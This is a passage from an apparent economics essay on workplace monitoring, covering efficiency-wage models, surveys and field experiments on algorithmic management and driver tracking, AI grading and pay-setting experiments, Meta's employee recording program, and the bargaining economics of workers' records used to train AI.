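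Data on work intensity are the best way to tell the two theories apart, because the theory of skill-biased change doesn't predict that people will work harder. Survey research that Guy and Skott cite found that effort in British workplaces increased during the 1990s. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that people in jobs more exposed to AI work longer hours, especially where AI makes monitoring more efficient. Wage data are less helpful. German workers who used a computer at work earned more than those who didn't, but two economists found a similar premium for using a pencil, so the computer premium isn't good evidence of a reward for skill.

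*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) estimates that automation accounts for 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between groups of American workers since 1980. About a fifth of that effect comes from pushing people out of jobs that paid them rents. Although these rents were lost to automation rather than monitoring, the estimate suggests that rents are large enough to affect the national wage structure, but that they matter less than the demand for labour.

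The two theories also lead to different policies. If skill is the problem, training is the obvious remedy, and using collective bargaining to hold up low wages risks unemployment. If monitoring is the problem, a union that bargains over the pace of work as well as pay can keep wages closer together without that risk. Firms would then have no reason to adopt techniques that are profitable only because they make people work harder. In another of Guy and Skott's simulations, firms switch to such a technique, which is 25 percent less productive but makes workers easier to monitor. Profits rise from 1.40 to 1.54, while wages fall from 4.91 to 4.12.

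### The case for closer monitoring

The excessive-monitoring result depends heavily on the basic model's assumption that there is only one level of effort and everyone already provides it, so monitoring can't add any output. When effort varies, monitoring can make the whole economy richer. In the first row of Guy and Skott's table, the workers whom firms monitor more closely end up with higher wages and less unemployment, and by the paper's measure of welfare they are better off even after counting the extra effort.

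Monitoring can also create jobs. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, a firm can dismiss a shirker but can't withhold any pay, so the punishment is a spell of unemployment. If there is no unemployment benefit, the firm has to pay

w = e + (e/q)(b/U + r).

Here q is how many times a year the firm would catch someone who shirked all the time, b is the share of jobs that end each year for other reasons, U is the unemployment rate and r is the rate at which workers discount the future. With e = 10, q = 4, b = 0.2, r = 0.05 and 5 percent unemployment, the wage is about $20. If q doubles, the wage could fall to about $15 at the same unemployment rate, or stay at about $20 with unemployment of 2.5 percent. In practice the wage and unemployment would both fall, by amounts that depend on how many more people firms want to hire when labour gets cheaper.

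The unemployed people in this model would work for less than the going wage, but no firm hires them because they can't credibly promise to work hard for it. With better monitoring, a firm relies less on that promise. This matters most for people who have trouble earning an employer's trust, such as someone with no references or a criminal record. Suppose such a person could produce $18 an hour and has an outside option worth $2. At q = 0.5, the firm would have to pay $20, so it doesn't hire them. At q = 2/3, it can offer $15, which leaves the worker with $5 after the cost of effort instead of $2. The firm might later monitor more closely and cut the wage to $12, but even then the worker would be no worse off than without the job.

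Rents also keep people out of good jobs. Because firms have to pay extra for some tasks, they hire too few people to do them, and Acemoglu and Restrepo find that firms also automate some tasks that people could do at a lower cost to society. If monitoring reduced the rent, firms would have less reason to buy the machine. (Records from monitoring may also train software that does the job, which works in the other direction.)

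Better information also gives employers more choice in how to pay. A salesperson on commission earns less in a bad month, even if sales fell only because customers had less money. An employer that can see how many calls the salesperson made can pay for the calls instead and bear the risk of a bad month itself.

Many workers would like the security of an hourly wage. Herbst (2026), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, offered data-entry workers a choice between a randomly chosen hourly wage and a fixed rate per piece. Hourly pay reduced the value of what a worker produced by about 9 percent, and low hourly offers attracted less productive people. Employers who expect these effects offer fewer hourly jobs. Herbst estimates that 55 percent of the workers would accept lower expected earnings for an hourly wage, but only 49 percent would get one in a competitive market. Records that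 showed who was productive could close some of that gap. But the gain would be small, because Herbst estimates the loss from this gap at 5 cents per hour of work. The experiment also covered only one kind of online job.

Diligent workers may benefit too. The basic model assumes that firms never blame anyone who worked hard, but a supervisor who goes by impressions sometimes will. Suppose he catches three quarters of shirkers but also wrongly blames a quarter of the people who worked. Working hard then raises the chance of getting paid only from one quarter to three quarters, so the firm has to offer $20, as it would if q were 0.5. A diligent worker is paid three times out of four, for an average of $15. If accurate records cleared everyone who had worked, the firm could offer $15 and pay it every time. Average pay would be the same, but nobody would lose a wage they had earned. Software that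 makes more mistakes than the supervisor would have the opposite effect.

### When every firm adopts it

All the examples with a fixed u describe one firm acting alone. But a worker's main alternative is usually a job at another firm, which can buy the same software. Suppose someone who turns down a job has an even chance of finding another at the going wage and otherwise gets nothing. When every firm pays $20, u is (20 − 10)/2 = 5, as before. A single firm that raises q to two thirds can pay as little as $15.

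If every firm does the same, the alternative job also pays $15. The outside option falls to $2.50, and the floor falls to $12.50. Firms that raise q to 0.8 can now pay $12.50, which reduces the outside option to $1.25, and so on. Pay drifts toward $10, which only just makes up for the effort. Each firm is only responding to what the others pay, so this can happen without collusion. The fall stops when further monitoring costs more than it saves, or when workers become scarce.

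Workers might well become scarce, because firms hire more people when labour is cheap. With full employment, anyone who turns down a job is sure to find another just as good, so a firm that cuts pay loses its staff. Acemoglu and Newman's equations imply that cheaper monitoring then raises wages, because firms spend less on watching people and competition for staff forces them to pay out what they save. If monitoring were free and perfect, everyone would earn what the last worker hired adds to output. That could be more or less than the old wage, depending on how quickly the output added by each extra worker falls as firms hire more.

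The same software could therefore lower pay in a region with few employers and many people out of work, and raise it in a city where firms compete for staff. Full employment in the model means a worker can change jobs immediately without losing anything. Few people can do that if changing jobs means moving house or giving up seniority, so the downward spiral probably describes low-paid work in most places better.

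AI also changes the work that firms monitor. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI makes acceptable work much easier to produce but really good work only slightly easier. Suppose a worker needs $10 to make careful work worth the effort and $4 for careless work. Careful work always passes inspection, and careless work passes half the time. A firm that pays only for work that passes has to pay $12 to get careful work. If AI lowers the two amounts to $9 and $1, the firm has to pay $16, because carelessness has become more tempting. The firm may give up on careful work and offer a worse job at lower pay. In the paper's model of the whole market, good jobs become less profitable and firms advertise fewer positions. This leaves workers with worse alternatives, which makes bad jobs still more attractive to employers. Monitoring that could tell careful work from work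 that merely passes would make the good job affordable again, at a wage below $16.

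## What monitoring does in real workplaces

Electronic monitoring is already common at work, especially in the United States. It is harder to tell how much of it uses AI, because surveys tend to put a camera over a loading dock in the same category as an AI model that scores phone calls.

### How common it is

The first comparable figures for several countries come from the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90 percent said their firm had at least one. The share averaged 79 percent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40 percent in Japan. These shares are high partly because the list is broad enough to include software that sets work schedules. The tools also do not necessarily use AI,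 according to *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, an OECD policy brief on the survey.

The gap between countries is wider for the tools that most affect a worker's pay or job. About 90 percent of the American managers reported software that evaluates workers, compared with 35 percent of the European managers and 11 percent of the Japanese. More than three quarters of the American managers said their firms had ten or more of the 15 tools. European firms are more likely to log working time and finished tasks than to collect phone calls, emails, locations or health data.

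American workers report less monitoring than American managers do. Hertel-Fernandez (2024) surveyed 1,273 workers for *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, and 68.5 percent reported at least one form of electronic monitoring. About 45 percent reported cameras, 37 percent productivity tracking and 27 percent location tracking. Some of the difference is probably due to workers not knowing about all the monitoring, since employers often don't have to tell them what they use. Firm size may explain more of it, because very small firms monitor less and have few mid-level managers to survey. In organisations with fewer than ten workers, 43 percent reported monitoring, compared with 88 percent in those with at least 1,000.

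A much larger survey, the American Job Quality Survey, reached 18,429 adults in early 2025 and asked only about technology that monitors work performance. About 42 percent of the US employees surveyed reported at least a little of this monitoring, including 12 percent who reported a lot, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). Another 17 percent weren't sure.

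In the European Union, 12 percent of workers say their employer monitors their calls or emails, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. The figure comes from a survey that the Joint Research Centre, the EU's in-house research body, ran in all 27 member states in 2024 and 2025. Monitoring is much more common among people who find work through online platforms. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, two thirds of the platform workers surveyed said their communications were monitored, and half said their screens were.

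Guy and Skott's theory of wage inequality, in which technology makes low-paid work easier to watch, predicts closer monitoring of low-paid workers. Hertel-Fernandez's survey found similar rates of monitoring at every level of pay and education. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the survey shows whether employers monitor workers but gives much less information about how closely. About 82 percent of Black workers reported monitoring, compared with 65 percent of white workers, a gap Hertel-Fernandez attributes to the jobs and industries they work in.

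Press reports and advocacy groups give a better idea of what the newest tools do. In 2026 Burger King announced Patty, a chatbot in employees' headsets that tracks whether cashiers forget to say please and thank you, according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). Bossware is the software and devices employers use to track workers' activity, location, communications or bodies. Some of these systems keep collecting data outside working hours and some try to detect workers' emotions, the journalist Lansing writes in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (2026). *Bossware Comes to California*, which the Berkeley Labor Center and a coalition of research and labour groups published in October 2026, names dozens of products and concludes that bossware is widespread across industries. But it rests on the accounts of 25 California workers, which are enough to show that these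 practices exist, but not how common they are.

### Tracking drivers

Some of the best evidence on the effects of monitoring comes from drivers, who spend the whole day out of their employer's sight. In Kenya, the owner of a minibus typically sets the driver a daily revenue target. The driver keeps whatever he collects above the target and the owner pays for repairs, so the driver earns more by cutting across rough ground to get past traffic, even if this damages the minibus.

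In *Monitoring in Small Firms*, Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024) fitted 255 minibuses in Kenya with devices that recorded location, hours, distance and safety violations, and randomly chose which owners could see the data over six months. All the drivers knew about the device, so any difference came from the owner's access to the data. By the fourth month, owners with access were spending roughly 45 percent less on repairs and making almost 14 percent more profit, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024). The World Bank put the extra profit at about $600 over the six months, for a device that cost $125.

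The drivers brought in as much money as before, but they had to work about 10 percent longer because they had given up some of the risky driving that saved time. The owners lowered the daily target by about 5 percent in return, but Schönholzer says the drivers gained nothing financially. If their take-home pay stayed the same, they earned about 9 percent less per hour, in a job where 14-hour days are common.

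Yet 98 percent of the drivers said they preferred working with the device. Owners had been so suspicious that careful drivers struggled to convince them they'd done nothing wrong, and the data improved the relationship. This resembles the case in the wage model where accurate records protect diligent workers from false blame.

An earlier version of the study, *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2021), used a model to estimate each side's gains and losses. The owner gained $41 and the driver lost $31, so about three quarters of the owner's gain came from the driver's income or leisure. The $41 is hard to reconcile with $600 of extra profit in six months, so the direction of these estimates is more believable than their size. The model also covers mainly the drivers' money, effort and risk, although the drivers valued trust highly. Passengers probably gained too,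 if less reckless driving made trips safer.

Taxi drivers in Senegal could refuse to let owners see what they were doing. For *Asymmetric Information and Digital Technology Adoption*, Houeix (2026) worked with the mobile-money company Wave on a way for drivers to accept digital payments. The payment history shows when a driver is working, although nobody designed the system for monitoring. Houeix randomly varied whether the owner in each of 608 owner-driver pairs could see every payment, a rough total or nothing.

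Surveyors then hailed 7,896 taxis across Dakar and noted the number plates. Drivers whose owners could see every digital payment appeared in this count 38 percent more often, even though these payments made up only about 13 percent of drivers' revenue. Owners who could see payments had about a third fewer defaults on the weekly rent, though that result is less certain. They were also 16 percent more likely to give the driver an upfront monthly payment, and fewer of them had stopped working with their driver after nine months. Owners' profits rose by an estimated 6 percent, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no gain. Drivers worked harder and got part of the benefit, through steadier jobs and some guaranteed pay.

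Half of the drivers had refused to sign up, by withholding the owner's phone number. Houeix went back to 433 of them and told some that the owner would not see their payments, which nearly doubled the share who signed up. The drivers who had refused were poorer, had less schooling and carried fewer passengers than the others. Houeix estimates that forcing everyone to use the version that showed payments to owners would have left the weaker drivers 8 percent worse off. Wave later hid the payments from owners by default. Most employees cannot refuse like this, because the employer can install the software on its own computers without asking them.

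Older evidence comes from American trucking, where economists have studied on-board computers since about 2000. Kelley and colleagues summarise the findings as higher productivity, greater efficiency and growth of the firms. The computers were not assigned at random, however. Companies that bought them early may also have been better managed in other ways, which would make the computers look more useful than they were. The reported gains are also gains to the firms, so they are not evidence of whether drivers benefited.

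### Gains in some firms, little on average

A 2023 meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues found that electronic monitoring had, on average, almost no effect on performance. The results from Kenya and Senegal are compatible with this finding, because effects in different workplaces can cancel out in an average. For example, the average would be zero if monitoring raised output by 10 percent in three workplaces, lowered it by 10 percent in three others and had no effect in four.

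Experiments may also be more common where monitoring can fix a lot. Kenyan minibus owners, for example, were losing money on damage they couldn't see, under a contract that rewarded drivers for causing it. An office manager who already reads everything her team writes would learn much less from software.

The effect a study finds also depends on which outcome it uses. In Kenya, minibus owners' profits rose by 14 percent but revenue per minibus didn't change, so a review that used revenue to measure drivers' performance would have recorded an effect of zero.

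In some workplaces, being watched makes people less productive. In a Chinese factory studied by Bernstein, workers shielded from view produced more than those managers could see. One plausible explanation is that workers know quicker methods than the official ones and avoid using them in front of a manager. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) cites an experiment by Dickinson and Villeval in which people put in less effort once monitoring passed a certain level. Heavy monitoring may signal distrust, and people who feel distrusted may stop doing more than the minimum.

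Monitoring may be worth the money to employers even though its average effect on performance is near zero. In the simplest wage model, the firm gains only by paying lower wages, and studies that measure only performance would miss that gain.

### AI as the judge

Almog and colleagues tested whether people work differently when they know an AI will judge them. In November 2024 they paid 208 Americans on Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies, to write captions for 20 photographs. They told a random half that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the other half that a graduate student would. In each group, a caption in the top 30 percent for its photograph earned a dollar. Both kinds of grader then scored all the captions out of nine.

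| | Expected a human judge | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 229 | 251 |
| Time per caption (seconds) | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote more in less time and pasted text twice as often, which suggests that more of them got help from another program. Almog and colleagues conclude that the quality of the work fell, but this depends on comparing captions of the same length. The graduate students gave slightly higher grades to the group that expected ChatGPT, because they liked long captions, so an employer that only wanted the captions people liked best would have been no worse off. Given how much the students favored length, the group's 22 extra characters should have added about 0.22 points,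 but the grades rose by only 0.10.

The employer would also have saved on grading, since ChatGPT graded everything for $11.67 while the three graduate students cost $6,480. A single student would have cost $2,160, still 185 times as much as ChatGPT. The experiment kept workers' total pay the same in both groups, so it can't show whether a real employer would have shared the savings. Workers were happier about a high score from a human than from ChatGPT, rating their happiness 4.41 out of 5 against 4.09.

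*When an AI Judges Your Work* held pay constant, but a second experiment let an AI set it. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) gave 382 players of the video game Minecraft three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the player earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly. The manager was a skilled human player, a human with advice from an AI, or one of two AI systems.

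Human managers rated 46 percent of the attempts as advanced and paid an average of 29 cents. An AI that applied fixed rules about game progress rated 1 percent as advanced and paid 18 cents, roughly 40 percent less. Workers rated by the AI did not, on average, consider their treatment less fair, and the experiment detected no loss of motivation. A low rating bothered people more when it came from a human. Dong and colleagues suggest that workers take a machine's judgment less personally because they don't suspect it of disrespect.

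The other AI, a decision tree trained on people's ratings of recorded games, paid only 11 cents, and both fairness ratings and motivation fell. Perhaps the pay cut was too large, or the ratings made less sense to the players.

The finding about motivation is weaker than the paper's title implies. The motivation players reported before each attempt changed by an estimated −0.07 under the rule-based AI, with a margin of error from −0.20 to 0.05, and by −0.14 under the decision tree. The experiment was therefore too small to rule out that the rule-based AI reduced motivation as much as the decision tree did.

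The game provides some evidence of how people feel when software gives them a disappointing score, but little evidence of how they respond to a pay cut. The average player lost 11 cents an attempt, or 33 cents in a session of about 40 minutes. Most were young men playing a game they already liked. They couldn't talk to each other, so nobody could find out that other managers paid more. An employee who loses 40 percent of a salary can compare pay with colleagues, look for another job or call a lawyer. The result is therefore most relevant to bonuses and performance ratings, where employers have some discretion and workers have no obvious figure for comparison. Neither AI manager was an LLM, and an LLM that could write a sympathetic explanation of each low rating might meet even less resistance.

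In the OECD survey, 60 percent of managers who use such software said it improved their decisions. But nearly two thirds reported at least one problem with it, most often that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision.

### Pace, anxiety and injuries

Workers under constant productivity monitoring report worse health and safety. In Hertel-Fernandez's survey, 46 percent of them said they worked faster than was healthy or safe, compared with 15 percent of workers with no electronic productivity monitoring. They were also more likely to report anxiety at work (53 percent compared with 41 percent). After adjusting for worker and workplace characteristics, 9.6 percent of the constantly monitored group had been injured at work in the past year, compared with 5.2 percent of the unmonitored group.

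The survey can't show that the monitoring caused the injuries. Employers may monitor people more closely in jobs that are already dangerous, and the adjustment can remove only the differences that the survey recorded. The number of injured people is also small, at about 90 across all levels of monitoring, or about 7 percent of respondents.

The purpose of monitoring seems to matter a great deal. Among monitored workers who strongly agreed that their employer used it for discipline, 57 percent said they worked too fast, compared with 14 percent of those who strongly disagreed. Hertel-Fernandez found no link between monitoring and unsafe speed or injuries where workers thought it was meant to protect their health or improve their performance. But people who are already hurt or exhausted may be more suspicious of their employer's motives, which could explain part of this pattern.

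Amazon's warehouses are the best-known case. Hertel-Fernandez cites a *Washington Post* investigation that found injury rates substantially higher than at other warehouse companies, and a survey of nearly 1,500 Amazon workers who reported more monitoring than in other jobs and a pace they considered unsafe. Washington state's labour inspectors cited the company for forcing people to work at dangerous speeds, partly through productivity tracking, but a judge later cleared it. The faster pace may get parcels to customers sooner, but if it does cause injuries, workers bear much of the harm.

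Kenya's minibuses show that tracking can also make work safer. Their owners could see speeding and off-road driving, and wanted less of both because they paid for the repairs. Tracking only how many items a warehouse worker picks gives managers no comparable reason to slow anyone down. Even in Kenya, the effect on drivers' health is unclear, because tracking also led them to spend more hours on the road.

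### Union organising

Unions can bargain for a share of whatever monitoring saves, which gives employers a reason to find out early who is organising one. Surveys of union organisers suggest that employers increasingly do so. Between 1999 and 2003, organisers reported electronic surveillance by the employer in 14 percent of elections held under the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union votes in private firms. The share rose to 32 percent between 2016 and 2021, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. Some of the rise may be because organisers have learned to look for surveillance. Both periods ended before LLMs could cheaply read a whole company's messages.

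In *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined how employers used technology against union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. They collected 142 documents, including legal filings, press articles, organisers' accounts and reports on leaked Amazon papers. They counted 33 instances of surveillance in these documents, 16 at Amazon, and also found other tactics, such as using technology to keep workers apart.

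The count doesn't measure how common such surveillance is, because Reiber and colleagues picked campaigns in which technology was already known to have played a part. They did not look for employers' accounts, and Reiber had helped organise the union at Boston University, which they acknowledge as a possible source of bias. The organisers' surveys have a similar slant. Neither source includes an estimate of how many campaigns failed because of surveillance, so the benefit to employers remains unknown.

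Surveillance might discourage organising even if no manager reads the messages. In Hertel-Fernandez's survey, 18 percent of workers thought their employer used monitoring technology to discourage them from discussing problems at work. Two thirds of those who strongly agreed also said they worked at an unsafe speed, a problem they would presumably want to discuss.

In the same survey, 85 percent of unionised workers reported monitoring, compared with 64 percent of other workers. Union members may know more about what their employer does, since some union contracts require the employer to tell them, so the gap doesn't show that monitoring does unions no harm. Sixty-five percent of unionised workers also said that the technology protected health and safety, compared with 37 percent of others, so a union may change what an employer uses the data for.

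### Pay

None of these studies measures how cheaper monitoring affects wages across a labour market. The surveys recorded which tools employers use and how workers feel, but did not track pay before and after the tools arrived. The Kenyan and Senegalese experiments tracked the terms between owners and drivers, but those were informal daily or weekly deals in which the driver kept the surplus, an arrangement very different from an hourly wage. Dong and colleagues measured bonuses of a few cents. The prediction that better detection lets employers cut wages toward workers' outside options is therefore largely untested.

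When the Kenyan owners could see more of what their drivers did, they asked them for less money each day, because a lower target made reckless driving less tempting. The simple model doesn't predict this, because it has only one kind of effort, which the firm always wants. In real jobs, an employer may use better information to ask for different work, and may have to offer something in return.

Even a good experiment on individual employers would not measure how pay changes once every employer has monitoring technology, because workers in the experiment can still leave for an employer without it. To measure that, researchers would have to introduce monitoring in whole towns chosen at random and compare pay there with pay in similar towns without it.

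Software can also lower wages without watching anyone work. According to Lansing, *Bossware Comes to California* describes "surveillance wages", in which an employer uses predictive analytics to estimate the lowest pay a person would accept. This could lower pay, though the effect is also unmeasured. An employer who can't tell whether an applicant would take $15 an hour or hold out for $18 may offer $18 to be safe. With a good enough prediction, it can offer $15 to those who would accept it.

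## When records of work train the software that can replace the worker

An employer that records work to check it also collects a detailed account of how people do their jobs, which AI can learn from. A call recording that shows whether a support agent was polite also shows how the agent calmed an angry customer. Software trained on such calls can pass the method on to other staff or eventually take the calls itself. This affects pay differently from catching shirkers, because the software strengthens the employer's bargaining position by leaving less work undone when someone leaves. The other jobs workers could take still set a floor under their wages.

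*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example from customer support, where an AI assistant learned from the conversations of successful agents and then advised a workforce of more than 5,000. Productivity rose by 15 percent on average. Novices gained the most, so the best agents had in effect trained people who could stand in for them.

### Meta's recordings

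In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers that recorded mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional images of the screen, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Meta called the program the Model Capability Initiative. A spokesman said Meta needed real examples of people using menus and buttons to build AI agents that help people with everyday computer tasks. In a memo, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them. Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews, so it was collecting these records for training from the start.

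When an employee asked about opting out, Bosworth said that nobody could on a work laptop. Meta excluded its European staff, whom privacy and labour laws protect from this kind of tracking. In the same week, the company confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. The recordings had barely begun, so software trained on them can't have replaced those people, but the timing did little to reassure the remaining staff.

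More than 1,800 employees signed a petition to scrap the program. In June Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes. It also widened the exemptions and said the software would summarise activity instead of storing the exact words people typed, according to heise's *After protests*. On June 22 Meta suspended the program, after it emerged that any employee could open the collected data (Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026)). The exposed records included private conversations and performance data, according to eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*, though Meta said it had no sign that anyone had looked at them improperly.

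The program was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta said it had not cancelled the program for good and that taking part would be optional if it resumed. The company has not explained how it used the data or whether it trained any model on them, so it is unclear whether the recordings made any employee easier to replace.

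Companies that can't record their own staff can pay for similar material. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work* reports that OpenAI has asked contractors to upload real files from past and current jobs, and that data vendors pay lawyers up to $130 an hour and medical fellows up to $450 to write questions and rank AI answers. These are top rates, but they suggest that recorded expertise can be worth a lot. An employer that records its own staff gets this expertise without paying them extra.

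### What workers do when they find out

In *Labor as Capital* (2025), Cullen, Li and Li tested how people react when they learn that records of their work can train AI. In early 2025 they showed each of 1,039 full-time US workers one of two short animated videos. Both described AI that helps with customer-service conversations, files expense reports and makes slides. Only one explained that AI can learn these skills from recordings of people at work.

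The researchers then asked about five ways of sharing knowledge with an employer: giving a recorded demonstration, writing detailed documentation, accepting more monitoring, handing over work-related material from private messages, and handing over such material from personal AI accounts. Refusals were 35 percent more common in relative terms among people who had seen the explanation, though only a minority in either group refused any of the five. Only one of the five differences is statistically significant on its own at the usual 5 percent level. People who had seen the explanation were also somewhat more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored channels, but that difference could be due to chance.

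These are mostly stated intentions, and people risk nothing by telling a researcher that they would refuse their boss. But the 2025 draft included a more concrete request, for permission to train AI on the answers people had just given. The explanation reduced consent by only about 3 percent.

A later draft, from March 2026, adds a test with real money. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, the researchers offered 971 people a $10 bonus for the use of their past survey data. Forty-one percent of those who had seen the explanation turned down the bonus, compared with 25 percent of the others. This is much better evidence that people will give up money to keep their data out of AI training. But unlike Meta's employees, the people surveyed were free to refuse.

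In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared professionals' willingness to share their know-how with AI systems and with other people. They gave 61 professionals a simulated task from their own line of work, such as handling a private complaint about a manager, and used software to turn their answers into reusable know-how. In the group asked to share it with human professionals, 30 of 31 people agreed, while a smaller majority, 23 of 30, agreed in the group asked to share it with AI systems. The groups were small, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

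### Why workers withhold knowledge

*Labor as Capital* models two periods, such as this year and next year. In the first year, the employer and the worker agree on a wage, and the worker then decides how much knowledge to put into the job. The employer can't make the wage depend on this choice, because it doesn't know what the worker knows until that knowledge appears in the records. AI learns from whatever the worker reveals. In the second year, they bargain again, and the employer can now use the AI if they don't reach a deal.

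Suppose a worker can produce $100,000 in each of two years, would earn nothing elsewhere, and splits the gains from any deal equally with the employer. Without AI, the wage is $50,000 in both years. Now suppose that by the second year, AI trained on everything the worker reveals could produce $40,000 a year on its own. Employing the worker that year adds only $60,000 to what the employer could get from the AI alone, so the wage falls to $30,000, even if the employer never uses the AI.

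The worker can respond by holding back half of what they know. This halves first-year output to $50,000 and what the AI can produce to $20,000. The second-year wage is then $40,000 instead of $30,000. If the worker would pay $4,000 to avoid the trouble of hiding what they know, hiding it is still worthwhile.

The employer loses from this too. Over the two years, the pair now produce $146,000, after subtracting the $4,000 nuisance from $150,000, compared with $200,000 before AI. If both foresee the hiding when they set the first wage, equal bargaining leaves each with $73,000 instead of $100,000. Cullen and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where hiding is free and complete and the AI learns nothing in the first year, the firm and every worker end up worse off than without AI. The loss can be smaller, or turn into a gain, if the AI is good enough to raise output.

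The employer in this example would do better to promise never to train AI on the records. But the promise is hard to believe, because once the records exist, breaking it would save $10,000 or more in wages. Employers do best when workers don't know about the training. An unsuspecting worker reveals everything, accepts $50,000 in the first year and unexpectedly gets $30,000 in the second.

Employers can also make it harder for workers to hide what they know. Software that logs every click, as Meta's did, records their habits without anyone having to write them down. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that people who work through an AI assistant may have to give up the assistant to withhold what they know. If hiding cost $15,000 instead of $4,000, the worker in the example would reveal everything.

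That worker could still ask for more money up front. If the employer has no other source for the records and the two have equal bargaining power, the worker gets $70,000 in the first year and $30,000 in the second, the same total as without AI. Workers who know the same things can't get this deal. If the AI copies the best worker on record, it will be just as good if the employer turns one of them away, so each gets $50,000 in the first year and $30,000 in the second. Hiding what they know doesn't help a worker either unless the others hide it too, because the AI can learn everything from a single colleague who doesn't.

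### Who owns the records

US law generally gives employees no explicit rights over the data their work generates. Cullen and colleagues asked the people who had seen the explanation about three alternatives. Individual ownership, which lets each worker refuse or sell the use of their own records, was liked by 64 percent according to the draft's chart, or about 70 percent according to its text. In the chart, 46 percent liked collective ownership, in which everyone in the same role decides together and shares the proceeds, and 46 percent liked a ban on training AI with work data. Most people would not take any pay cut for a policy they supported.

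Individual ownership of work records can be worth nothing to workers. Suppose an employer would gain $10,000 from AI trained on either of two workers' records, and nothing more from adding the other's. If one worker refuses, the employer can use the other's records and lose nothing, so neither worker can charge for them. If the workers own the records collectively, a refusal covers both sets and costs the employer the full $10,000. With equal bargaining power, the workers would then get $5,000 between them.

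There is a hint of this in the 2025 survey, though the estimates are too imprecise to rely on. The researchers asked people what they would charge to take a long follow-up survey designed to train AI. Those who had seen the explanation asked for $13 more than those who hadn't, but only $4 more when the question mentioned that the researchers might use someone else's data instead.

Individual ownership of records can leave workers worse off than having no AI. Suppose three people in the earlier example know the same things. Each can withdraw their own records, but an AI trained on the other two workers' records is just as good, so the second-year wage still falls to $30,000. Nobody hides knowledge, because doing so would no longer benefit them, and the firm loses no output. But each worker earns $80,000 over the two years, compared with $100,000 without AI. With collective ownership, the employer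 would have no workers and no AI if the two sides failed to agree. The second-year wage therefore returns to $50,000, and workers get half of anything the AI adds to output.

*Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) lists intellectual property protection for workers' expertise as one of nine policy directions. Such protection would do little for interchangeable workers if each held it separately.

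### How much collective ownership adds

Two people's records rarely overlap completely. In the table below, the AI's value with only one worker's records varies, while its value with both workers' records stays at $10,000. Each worker who sells separately gets half of the value the AI would lose if they refused and the other worker sold.

| AI's value with one worker's records | Cost of one refusal | Each worker's share, selling separately | Each worker's share, selling together |
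|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $2,500 |
| $8,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| $5,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| $0 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 |

A large call centre is probably close to the top row, because the AI learns very little from the thousandth agent's calls. In the bottom row the AI needs both workers, and they do better by selling their records separately. Cullen and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that records are substitutes, but a surgeon and an anaesthetist might fit it. People with no close substitute can also get more from an individual right. A film star's consent, for example, is worth a lot because nobody else has the same face. In 2023 the Screen Actors Guild, the US performers' union, won contract terms that stop studios from training AI avatars on film recordings without consent.

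Differences in skill can also divide a union. Suppose the AI is worth $9,000 with only the best worker's records, $2,000 with only a colleague's and $10,000 with both. Selling separately, the best worker gets $4,000 and the colleague $500. Selling together, they get $5,000, only $500 more in total, and an equal split would leave the best worker $1,500 worse off than selling alone. A split of $4,250 and $750 would leave both better off, but they would have to agree on whose records matter most.

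Even workers of equal skill may be tempted to make a separate deal. In the top row, the employer could offer one of them $3,000 to do so. That worker would gain $500, the employer would save $2,000 and the other worker would get nothing. Collective ownership therefore has to stop members from selling on their own.

The workers' refusal can't stop the employer from getting similar data elsewhere. If contractors' files or a general-purpose model can already provide AI worth $8,000, refusing costs the employer only $2,000 and earns the workers $1,000. That may become the usual case as general models improve. Cullen and colleagues argue that even very capable AI would still need examples of how a particular firm works. This is plausible for dealing with the firm's clients and unusual exceptions, but less so for filing expense reports.

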